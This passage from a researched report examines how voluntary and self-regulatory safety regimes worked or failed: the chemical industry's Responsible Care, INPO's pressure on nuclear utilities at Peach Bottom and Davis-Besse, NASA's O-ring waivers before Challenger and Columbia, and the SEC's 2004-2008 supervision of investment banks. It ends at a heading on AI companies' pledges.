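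From 2002 the American association moved towards requiring certification by outside auditors. There is less evidence that this change worked than there is that the earlier version failed. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King wrote that the industry had at first resisted his findings, but then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. He thought his later research "seems to suggest" that these changes had helped, because participants had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing the generation of toxic chemicals. This finding does not compare releases before and after certification. King also reported that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears, which could happen whether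 or not pollution fell.

### How INPO put pressure on utilities

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island concluded that meeting government requirements was not enough to make a nuclear plant safe. It told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the utilities gave that job to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, describes how INPO worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO sent a team to each plant about once every 17 months and judged it against standards that were broader and more demanding than the law. It had no legal power over the utilities and relied on pressure from their peers.

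The teams included people on loan from other utilities, who knew from their own jobs what a well-run control room looked like. After a visit, INPO went through its findings with the chief executive and graded the plant, with 5 as the lowest grade. Joseph Rees wrote in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, that its president showed every utility's grades by name at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive with a bad plant had to sit there while his peers saw its grade.

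The reports also went to an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities had set up together. It insured their property and paid part of the cost of replacement electricity when a plant was out of action. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) cites a ratings agency's judgement that the company underwrites essentially all the property insurance of US nuclear utilities. A utility that lost this cover would have had few alternatives. Because the insurer is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, the other utilities bear the losses at a badly run plant. Federal law also makes them share the cost of compensating the public if claims from a severe accident exceed the responsible plant's own insurance.

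The Commission could still fine a utility or shut its plant. GAO found no evidence that the Commission was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, though in 1982 it had cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. From August 1990 it required its resident inspectors to read INPO's reports, but they could not keep copies or base regulatory action on a report.

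### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how far these pressures could move a reluctant company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the Commission with a reply (Austin, 1988).

After an inspection in December 1984, INPO told the company's top two executives that performance was declining and that managers were unwilling to enforce standards. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". INPO sent another team in April 1986, and Pate met the two executives privately that month. In October INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. The Commission was also concerned, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in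 November.

In late 1986 the company assigned six General Electric engineers to the shifts to help make the operators more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to managers, without result, and then to the Commission. On 31 March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty.

Practice at Peach Bottom evidently differed greatly from the written rules. The company's own investigation collected allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some time in the preceding months. People also told investigators about video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. According to one account, operators treated the written operating procedures only as guidelines.

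INPO had identified the weak management more than two years before the shutdown, but it raised the plant's grade only months before the sleeping came to light. Many of the problems occurred on the overnight shift, when a visiting team would be less likely to see normal behaviour. Pate complained that the situation was worse than the company's managers had told INPO. King and Lenox write that INPO twice disclosed its assessment to the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case, but they do not name the plants. At Peach Bottom, contractors alerted the Commission, and Pate's letter came nine months after the shutdown order.

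Even then, the company was slow to accept that the trouble went beyond the control room. In September 1987 the Commission's chairman rebuked the company's executives, and a spokesman said it was the strongest rebuke he had ever heard from the chairman, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1987). Pate wrote that the chief operating officer described the Commission's reaction as about what he had expected, just one of the necessary hurdles. INPO inspected the plant again that month and put it back in the lowest category. At a meeting in October, Pate wrote, the chief executive asked in effect why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

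Pate then bypassed the executives and wrote to the board committee that shift workers and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held to account. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior officials at the Commission. Austin replied that the letter raised no new substantive issues and that the company had been tackling the problems since 1984. He also said its senior management accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response. By then the company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organisation. Austin and the chief executive both gave up their posts later that year.

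The Commission eventually let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times (*NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*) reported that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for modifications and replacement power.

Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but the Peach Bottom case only partly supports that judgement. Philadelphia Electric's chief executive knew his plant's grade and heard repeated criticism from his peers, yet the problems continued until a government agency closed the plant. After that, INPO's criticism carried more weight because it went to people who controlled the company's insurance, its licence and the chief executive's job.

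INPO's overall effect is harder to measure than Responsible Care's. Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

### Davis-Besse and the secrecy of the grades

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that boric acid, leaking for years, had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the pressurised cooling water. The plant had regular INPO inspections, the industry's insurance and Commission inspectors on site, but none of these had revealed the damage. The Commission had wanted plants at high risk of this kind of leak to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001, but it let the owner, FirstEnergy, keep Davis-Besse running until February 2002.

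An earlier failure at the same plant suggests that inspectors who concentrate on supervision and procedures can overlook such damage and give the plant a good report. According to GAO, a special Commission team examined Davis-Besse's management in the summer of 1984. The system that supplied water to the plant's steam generators later failed after a series of equipment failures and operator errors. Commission staff concluded that inspections focused on management had not revealed how extensively the equipment could fail, and the agency began to examine individual safety systems in depth. INPO's evaluations resembled the older inspections, though they were more comprehensive.

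People living near a plant could not see its grade, because INPO shared its reports only with its members, the insurer and the Commission. INPO told GAO that publication would make people at the plants less candid, and that a utility that feared public criticism would become defensive and aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. This concern is reasonable, but Pate's letter describes Philadelphia Electric's managers as defensive for years while the reports were private.

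Over two years, the Commission decided about 12 times not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry in confidence. GAO recommended that the Commission issue the notices anyway. Outsiders also had no access to INPO's grades, so they could not check whether the grades predicted serious problems or whether INPO had been too generous to a plant such as Davis-Besse.

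### Which differences mattered

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| **Observation** | Members assessed themselves; outside review was optional | Visiting teams inspected every plant |
| **Consequence** | Private urging, with no expulsions | A grade that other chief executives and the insurer saw |
| **Shared liability** | A shared reputation | A shared reputation, a shared insurer and shared accident costs |
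| **Regulator** | Enforced environmental law but did not oversee the code | Inspected the same plants and could close them |

The nuclear programme had all four advantages, so comparing it with Responsible Care cannot show how much each one contributed. It also had other advantages. King and Lenox note that it involved fewer companies and that government regulation reduced competition between them. A utility that spent more on safety was therefore less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival.

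The chemical distributors are an intermediate case. No regulator backed their code, but pressure from large customers led them to enforce it with mandatory audits and expulsions. This evidence is about enforcement, and Nash could point to no study of whether the distributors' chemicals caused less harm as a result.

King and Lenox proposed that a voluntary code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not share its interests. INPO's inspectors were well informed, but the utilities had created INPO and paid for it. The Commission was independent of the utilities but did not learn that operators at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty until contractors reported it.

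## NASA's launch rules before the Challenger accident

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. NASA had no outside regulator that could stop a launch the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could stop a utility from running a reactor. It wrote its own launch rules, and its managers decided when to waive them. Unlike the operators at Peach Bottom, those managers held most of the meetings and signed most of the forms the rules required. Later in 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reported on how the shuttle came to fly with a joint seal that engineers had criticised since 1977.

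### The seal's criticality rating

The company Morton Thiokol built each booster from stacked steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, with the second as a backup to the first.

NASA rated every component by what would happen if it stopped working. As the Rogers Commission explains, Criticality 1 meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. Criticality 1R (R for redundant) meant that this would happen only if the backup failed too. A 1977 rule required most of the shuttle's systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission safely after one failure. A Criticality 1 component did not meet this rule, so it could fly only with a waiver.

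A 1977 test showed that pressure inside the booster bent the joint open, although the designers had expected it to close more tightly. The second ring could then lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. NASA nevertheless rated the joint 1R in 1980, and wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the motor had reached about 40% of its maximum pressure.

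Marshall changed the rating to 1 in December 1982. In March 1983 Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, signed the waiver less than a week before the next launch. Two other officials said in interviews that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied that the two were connected.

The new rating meant that the joint had no reliable backup, but many managers continued to count on one. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, testified that he had approved the waiver on the assumption that both rings would work in most cases. Problem reports continued to list the joint under its old rating, 1R, and one tracking system at Marshall still did so five weeks after the accident.

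### What reached the flight readiness review

Before each launch, NASA held a flight readiness review with four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready (Level IV). Project managers at centres such as Marshall reviewed those certificates (Level III) and reported to the programme manager in Houston (Level II). Senior officials met for the final review about two weeks before launch (Level I). The Rogers Commission found that NASA had followed this procedure for Challenger, but that several inches of review paperwork contained no mention of the O-ring problem.

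Warnings tended to lose detail as they passed to higher levels of review. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and soot got past the first ring in several joints. Thiokol presented its analysis to a review at Marshall in an 18-page briefing that listed low temperature as a factor. By the Level I review, the briefing was a single page that omitted temperature and described the risk as acceptable, partly because of redundancy. NASA had officially stopped treating the joint as redundant more than two years earlier.

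A rule change had also reduced what Level III had to report to Level II. Until 1983, Level III had to report every problem with flight-critical hardware. NASA then limited the requirement to problems with parts that several projects shared or with the connections between those projects' hardware. The official who proposed the change later described it as an attempt to streamline the system. Marshall sent none of its monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 to Level II's managers.

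### The launch constraint and its waivers

A launch constraint was a problem serious enough to justify not launching. According to a 1980 Marshall letter, any open problem with critical hardware counted as a launch constraint until engineers had resolved it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

By that standard, damage to the O-rings should probably have been a constraint by early 1984, when hot gas eroded two of them on one flight. Thiokol calculated that the gas could eat no more than 0.090 inches into a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Marshall therefore recorded that the problem was not a constraint, while accepting that more erosion was possible. The managers relied on the argument that erosion would do no harm, although the letter required a reason to think that it would not recur.

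In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The gas had eroded the first ring to a depth of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the ring had apparently never sealed. The second ring had held but was also damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on later flights, then waived it six times in a row.

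Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint required him to show at each readiness review that recent damage was within past experience and that the earlier analysis still held. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, thought a constraint meant that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed that the problem was under control. Under Mulloy's interpretation, a flight could satisfy the constraint while using the same faulty joint design as the previous flight.

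An observer would have good reason to question the waivers. The same manager imposed the constraint and waived it, he never refused a waiver, and hot gas reached the seals again on five of the six flights. NASA's rules required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints, but Marshall did not.

Mulloy had a technical argument. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by forcing air into it. Mulloy believed that at the old test pressure, the protective putty in front of the rings had hidden a ring that could not seal. NASA doubled the pressure on the nozzle joints so that the test would detect such a ring. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings during launch. Nozzle seals were damaged on 12% of flights whose joints had been tested at the lowest pressure NASA used, and on 88% of those tested at the highest.

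Marshall also recorded the constraint against the nozzle joint, which still had a 1R rating, instead of the joints between the booster's cases, which had the more serious rating of 1. The failure of one of those case joints destroyed Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis was wrong for the nozzle, it was suspect for the other joints.

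In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, though the company was still looking for a solution. Russell drafted the request. When the Commission's chairman asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." He said Marshall had wanted to clear problems that had been open for a long time. On 23 January 1986 Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake, made after he had rejected the request, and that it was why the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review. But the Level I review took place eight days before the entry. The Commission found no record of a waiver for Challenger's flight.

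### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. That evening they held a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

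Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to fill the gap in time. He later compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. When NASA's managers asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy challenged Thiokol's reading of the data. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended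 launching.

In an ordinary review, the contractor had to prove that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that on this occasion "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he had not noticed the change until days later. The evidence was too weak to prove that the hardware was ready or that it wasn't, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

The managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. The Commission later included the flights without damage and found that gas or heat had affected the rings in the joints between the cases on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. Nobody had done this analysis before the launch, though it would have strengthened the engineers' argument.

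People on the call also disagreed about what an existing rule meant. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, understood that NASA had approved the motor only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours at 100 degrees below zero.

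Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones. According to testimony, he asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He told the Commission that he might have used some of those words while asking whether a 53°F limit was logical. He maintained that the launch had violated no criterion and needed no waiver.

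Around 11.30 that night, Mulloy telephoned the Level II programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, to discuss a written criterion that the launch would exceed. High seas might delay the ships that collected the spent boosters, and NASA could lose some parachutes. He did not mention the argument about the seals, which he regarded as a Level III matter that he and his colleagues had settled. Aldrich and the official who led the Level I review testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director had not known either, and said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

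### How damage came to seem normal

Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly conformed to NASA's rules and to its ordinary ways of judging risk. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a volume of NASA history, cites the O-ring damage as a leading example of what she called the normalisation of deviance.

The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. When the first erosion appeared in November 1981, nobody raised it at the readiness review for the next flight. By 1984 engineers had calculated a limit for the damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. Reviewers then compared new damage with earlier damage instead of with the original design. After soot got past the rings in January 1985, Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Each decision accepted only slightly more damage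 than the one before, so nobody had to decide to fly with a dangerous seal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this decision-making to Russian roulette.

Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for how specialisation and hierarchy can keep people from seeing a danger even when nobody hides it. Thiokol's seal engineers knew the joint in detail, while senior officials saw a line or a page about it among thousands of other components. This fits the shrinking briefings of 1985, but it is not the whole explanation. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a full history of the O-ring damage, which the Commission thought was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. But Thiokol and Marshall ended the briefing by advising that the damage was acceptable and that it was safe to keep flying.

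Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan in one respect, since even he had been comfortable continuing to fly at normal temperatures. But not everyone had come to accept the damage. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a similar failure in a joint between the cases could kill the crew. Later that year another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He admitted to the Commission that he had not told "the right people".

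### The case for schedule pressure

The competing explanation is that managers recognised the danger and gave way to pressure to fly. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

NASA was under heavy pressure to fly often, having promised routine, economical flights and published a plan in 1985 to reach 24 a year by 1990. The Commission found that nine flights in 1985 had strained the system, and doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 scheduled for 1986. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly said he had felt pressure from Marshall on the call, whereas Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

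NASA had called off a launch because of crosswinds the day before the accident, so its managers would accept a delay for a hazard they recognised. Launching with a seal they thought likely to fail would also have been a bad way to protect the schedule. But schedule pressure could have influenced them without their believing the seal was likely to fail. It could have made them demand more proof from the engineers who wanted to wait than from those who thought it was safe to fly.

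Vaughan acknowledged the pressure but thought it had become part of how people at NASA judged what was reasonable, so they did not see themselves as choosing between safety and the schedule. The record from 1981 to 1985 fits her account better than it fits a knowing gamble, because engineers and managers documented the damage and argued openly about whether it was tolerable. The teleconference is harder to reconcile with her account, because the contractor's engineers had advised against launching and managers pressed them to reconsider. Marshall also broke a written rule by not reporting the launch constraint, though the Commission did not establish that anyone had done so knowingly.

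### Columbia

After the Challenger accident, the Commission recommended that NASA set a flight rate that matched its resources, according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. NASA redesigned the joint and created a safety office at headquarters. On 1 February 2003, it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven. Insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth.

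The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that people throughout NASA had tolerated foam problems without sufficient engineering justification, and that safety staff had not spoken up. The shuttle's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the orbiter, but foam had come off on many flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers again had to prove there was a danger, this time without the images that might have shown it.

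The new safety office had not become the independent check that the Rogers Commission wanted, because the programmes and centres still funded safety work. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the Board's report, which lists among the causes of the Columbia accident schedule pressures and mistakenly treating the shuttle as operational when it was still developmental. NASA had reduced its safety staff before the Challenger accident on the same assumption that the shuttle was operational.

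Different managers repeated the pattern before the Columbia accident 17 years later, which makes it harder to blame either accident on a few individuals. The repetition does not settle the dispute between Vaughan and her critics, because both the tolerated damage and the schedule pressure had returned. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with Vaughan, but this is not independent confirmation. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that presents history as a cause of the accident.

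## Voluntary supervision of Wall Street's investment banks, 2004 to 2008

In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, began a voluntary programme for supervising investment banks, called Consolidated Supervised Entities. The SEC already oversaw the banks' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities for customers, and the programme extended that oversight to the holding companies that owned them. The five largest American investment banks that had no other government supervisor for the whole company joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. By the end of September 2008, Bear Stearns and Lehman had collapsed, Merrill had agreed to a takeover, and the SEC had ended the programme.

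### What the banks wanted and what they agreed to

The banks joined partly because a European Union directive required them to show that an American regulator supervised the whole group, or face significant restrictions on their European business. They worried about extra capital charges and about having to set up a separate European holding company.

The programme also offered them easier capital rules. A broker-dealer must hold net capital, a cushion that lets it repay customers and creditors if it fails. To calculate this capital, the firm normally deducts a fixed percentage, called a haircut, from the value of each security it owns, in case the price falls. The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, the 2004 rule that created the programme, let members calculate these deductions with their own mathematical models. According to GAO's *Financial Markets Regulation*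 (2009), a study for Congress, the SEC expected the deductions to shrink, so it set capital minimums and required a broker-dealer to notify the SEC if its capital before deductions fell below $5 billion.

In return, each holding company accepted several conditions:

- It had to maintain and document a system for controlling risk across the whole group.
- It had to calculate its capital under the Basel standards, which are international rules for banks, and tell the SEC if the ratio fell below 10% or was likely to.
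- It had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans, which are loans with no collateral behind them.
- It had to report regularly on its finances and let SEC inspectors examine the books of the holding company and of any affiliate that had no regulator of its own.

A team of three SEC monitors followed each bank and met its risk managers every month. The programme had about 13 monitors and seven inspectors for all five banks. A bank could withdraw at any time.

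### How Bear Stearns met the rules and collapsed

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and had invested heavily in mortgage-backed securities. In June 2007, two hedge funds it managed collapsed after losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people who do not meet the normal requirements for income or credit history. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that the bank was running out of cash, and lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency funding on Friday 14 March, and by Sunday JP Morgan had agreed to buy the bank.

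Senator Charles Grassley then asked the SEC's Office of Inspector General to examine how the agency had supervised Bear Stearns. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) concluded that the bank had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements through its final week. The bank had to hold $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities, and in early March it had as much as $21 billion. The auditors took these figures from the bank and the SEC and did not recalculate them.

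A bank could satisfy the capital rule while borrowing a great deal, because the rule gave assets different weights according to their estimated risk:

*Basel capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets*

*Gross leverage = total assets ÷ equity*

Suppose a bank has $330 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital, all of it equity. Its leverage is 33 to 1, about the same as Bear Stearns's, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out nearly all its equity. If the average risk weight is 30%, those assets count as only $99 billion, and the bank passes the 10% test.

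The ratio did not reassure lenders. By March 2008, investors wanted 4.6 percentage points more interest on one of Bear Stearns' ten-year bonds than on US government debt, up from 3.62 points when the bank issued the bond not long before. The bank also relied more on secured loans than it had previously. The auditors took this as a sign that lenders did not think the bank had enough capital to justify extensive unsecured lending.

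Bear Stearns planned for liquidity problems more strictly than the written rule required. The rule assumed that a bank in trouble might lose its unsecured loans for a year but could still borrow against good collateral. By late 2006, Bear Stearns's managers were using a 60-day forecast that did not assume secured loans would always be available, and they had begun to arrange committed credit lines. These precautions were not enough to save the bank when it later lost much of its secured borrowing within days.

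Erik Sirri, who directed the SEC division that ran the programme, defended the people who wrote the rule. In testimony reported by ThinkAdvisor (2009), he said that no holding company's pool of cash could withstand a run, and that supervisors had not expected one at a well-capitalised securities firm. The SEC added that no other regulatory model for banks had accounted for a complete loss of secured funding. Bear Stearns had carried out a policy that did not serve its purpose, which Bromley and Powell would call means-ends decoupling. Sirri's defence is more convincing for 2004 than for 2007, because by then the bank's own planning had shown the weakness of the official test.

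### What the supervisors knew

The Basel standards called on supervisors to intervene before a bank's capital fell below the minimum and, if the bank's risks warranted it, to make it raise more. The SEC Office of Inspector General hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, to review the staff's records. He and the auditors found that SEC staff had noticed many of the dangers at Bear Stearns but had done little to make the bank reduce them.

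Before the bank joined in November 2005, staff knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits, but they made no effort to restrict those holdings. In 2006, trouble at one of the bank's subsidiaries alerted staff to the kinds of risk that led to the subprime crisis less than a year later. They did not press the bank to hold fewer subprime loans or to test whether it could survive a collapse of the subprime market.

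The staff also knew about weaknesses in the bank's risk department. Its risk managers specialised in complex derivatives, although the bank was increasingly concentrated in mortgages. The department was understaffed, and those who checked the traders' models sat at the same desk as the traders. Kyle concluded that a review of the mortgage models that should have taken place before February 2007 was still unfinished when the bank collapsed 13 months later.

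One of Kyle's criticisms casts some doubt on the bank's record of compliance. Bear Stearns had lent to struggling hedge funds, including one of its own, against mortgage securities. If a fund could not repay, the bank would bear the losses as though it owned the securities. Kyle thought that the bank should have held at least as much capital as if it owned them, and that it may have held less than the Basel standards required. He found no evidence that SEC staff had pushed for significantly more capital.

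He also found no sign that the staff had required or even informally pressed the bank to raise new equity before March 2008. They acted as though they had no mandate to do so while the ratio stayed above 10%, so in practice the rule's minimum was the most they would ask for. They also never discussed with the directors or chief executive of any of the five banks how much risk the bank was willing to take.

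Managers in Sirri's division called the audit "fundamentally flawed". They said Bear Stearns' risk scenarios were consistent with industry practice and that the whole banking sector had failed to foresee how far the housing market would fall. Hindsight probably made some of the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The auditors said they had not tried to establish why the bank collapsed and had no specific evidence that any of the lapses contributed to it.

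The supervision also had some effect. SEC staff told GAO that their reviews had led four of the banks to change how they calculated capital. The auditors knew of one occasion when a bank had to report an actual or likely breach of the 10% ratio, and they thought the staff had handled it reasonably. The staff did respond to problems with the banks' figures, but Bear Stearns's figures were acceptable, so the staff would have had to act there on their own judgement.

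### Steps that the SEC skipped

The SEC was supposed to inspect each bank before admitting it to the program, to check the bank's description of its risk controls. It approved four of the five banks before the inspections were complete, and two of them before they had replied to the inspectors' letter listing problems. SEC staff said they had discussed the problems with the banks and were comfortable with the answers.

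Inspectors found that Bear Stearns had not kept the working papers from its internal audits. Two SEC offices agreed that the bank had to resolve the problem before it could join the supervision program, but the SEC admitted the bank before the inspectors had sent their formal letter. The bank later said it had fixed the problem, but nobody at the SEC verified this.

The 2004 rule also required each bank's external auditors to report on its risk controls. SEC staff let the banks' internal auditors do this work instead. The Inspector General found nothing that authorized the staff to make this change, and recommended that they either enforce the rule or ask the SEC's commissioners to approve the exception.

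In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, began moving responsibility for inspections from one office to another. The old office stopped following up its findings because inspections were no longer its job. The new office did not follow them up either, because it thought the old office was still responsible for them and did not consider them important. Neither office inspected the whole of Bear Stearns before it collapsed, except when the bank applied to join the programme. There is stronger evidence that the SEC departed from its own procedures than that the bank broke the programme's rules.

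### Whether the 2004 rule let leverage soar

According to a popular account of the financial crisis, the rule caused the banks' failures by letting them borrow far more than before. Lee Pickard, who had held Sirri's position in the 1970s, alleged this in The New York Sun. RealClearMarkets' *The SEC Killed Wall Street On April 28, 2004* (2009) gives a fuller version, in which the SEC removed an old leverage limit of 15 to 1. Hansen's *The 2004 Banking Leverage Rule Change* (2009) quotes a New York Times headline, "Agency's '04 Rule Let Banks Pile Up New Debt". The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Alan Blinder repeated the claim, according to Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change Helped Cause the Crisis* (2012).

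The two ratios in the claim are not comparable. The 15-to-1 limit applied to a broker-dealer's debt relative to its net capital, whereas the 33-to-1 ratio at Bear Stearns was the holding company's total assets relative to its equity. A broker-dealer could also avoid the 15-to-1 limit by holding net capital of at least 2% of certain sums, mostly money that customers owed it. SEC staff told GAO that most broker-dealers with customer accounts had chosen this option. GAO concluded that neither the banks nor their broker-dealers had faced an explicit limit on simple leverage before or after the SEC created the programme.

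GAO also compared the ratio of assets to equity at four of the five holding companies, leaving out Bear Stearns:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goldman Sachs** | 34.5 | 18.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| **Lehman Brothers** | 28.4 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| **Merrill Lynch** | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| **Morgan Stanley** | 22.5 | 24.2 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

Leverage rose at all four banks between 2003 and 2007, but three of them had been more leveraged in 1998 than in 2006. Merrill's ratio barely changed between 2004 and 2006, then jumped in 2007.

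In a speech in April 2009, Sirri said that the SEC "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004". The financial economist Andrew Lo drew attention to this correction in *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (Lo, 2012), a review of 21 books about the crisis. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Andrew Lo reviews 21 books on the financial crisis* (2011), he wrote that the 2004 amendment did not change the banks' leverage restrictions.

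James Kwak replied in The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) that Sirri's statement was true "only in a very narrow sense". He agreed that the permitted leverage ratio had not changed, but pointed out that the SEC had changed the net capital rule. If a bank's models produced smaller deductions, its broker-dealer could hold larger positions with the same capital. SEC staff told GAO that the broker-dealers had generally not done this. Officials at one of the banks said that its deductions had fallen, but that market conditions and business opportunities had probably increased its leverage. The SEC staff and the bank officials both had an interest in playing down the rule's effect. The evidence refutes the claim that the SEC abolished a leverage limit, but it does not rule out a smaller effect through the models.

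The Inspector General's audit partly supported the story. It described the old 15-to-1 limit, noted that the programme had no leverage limit, and said that Bear Stearns was highly leveraged "as a result". A fairer criticism is that the SEC could have set a leverage limit for the whole group in 2004 but did not. Its staff told GAO that a simple limit treats safe and risky assets alike and encourages banks to move risks off their balance sheets. Banking regulators nevertheless used such a limit alongside their risk-based ratios, to guard against risks those ratios missed.

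### The end of the programme

On 15 September 2008 Lehman Brothers announced that it would file for bankruptcy, and Bank of America announced that it would buy Merrill Lynch. Six days later, the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies under its supervision. Cox announced the end of the programme that month.

In *Statement Of SEC Chairman Cox On IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, Cox (2008) said the past six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the programme had a weaker perceived mandate and was less effective because banks could withdraw from it. In July he had asked Congress for a mandatory system, with powers to set capital standards and to restrict a bank's business if its capital or liquidity fell too low.

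His explanation fits the staff's reluctance to demand more than the 10% minimum. But a bank that withdrew would have risked the European restrictions it had joined the program to avoid, so the threat of withdrawal was probably weaker than he implied. The SEC also needed no new powers to finish its inspections before admitting the banks, or to check whether Bear Stearns had started keeping its audit papers.

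## AI companies' joint pledges of 2023 and 2024

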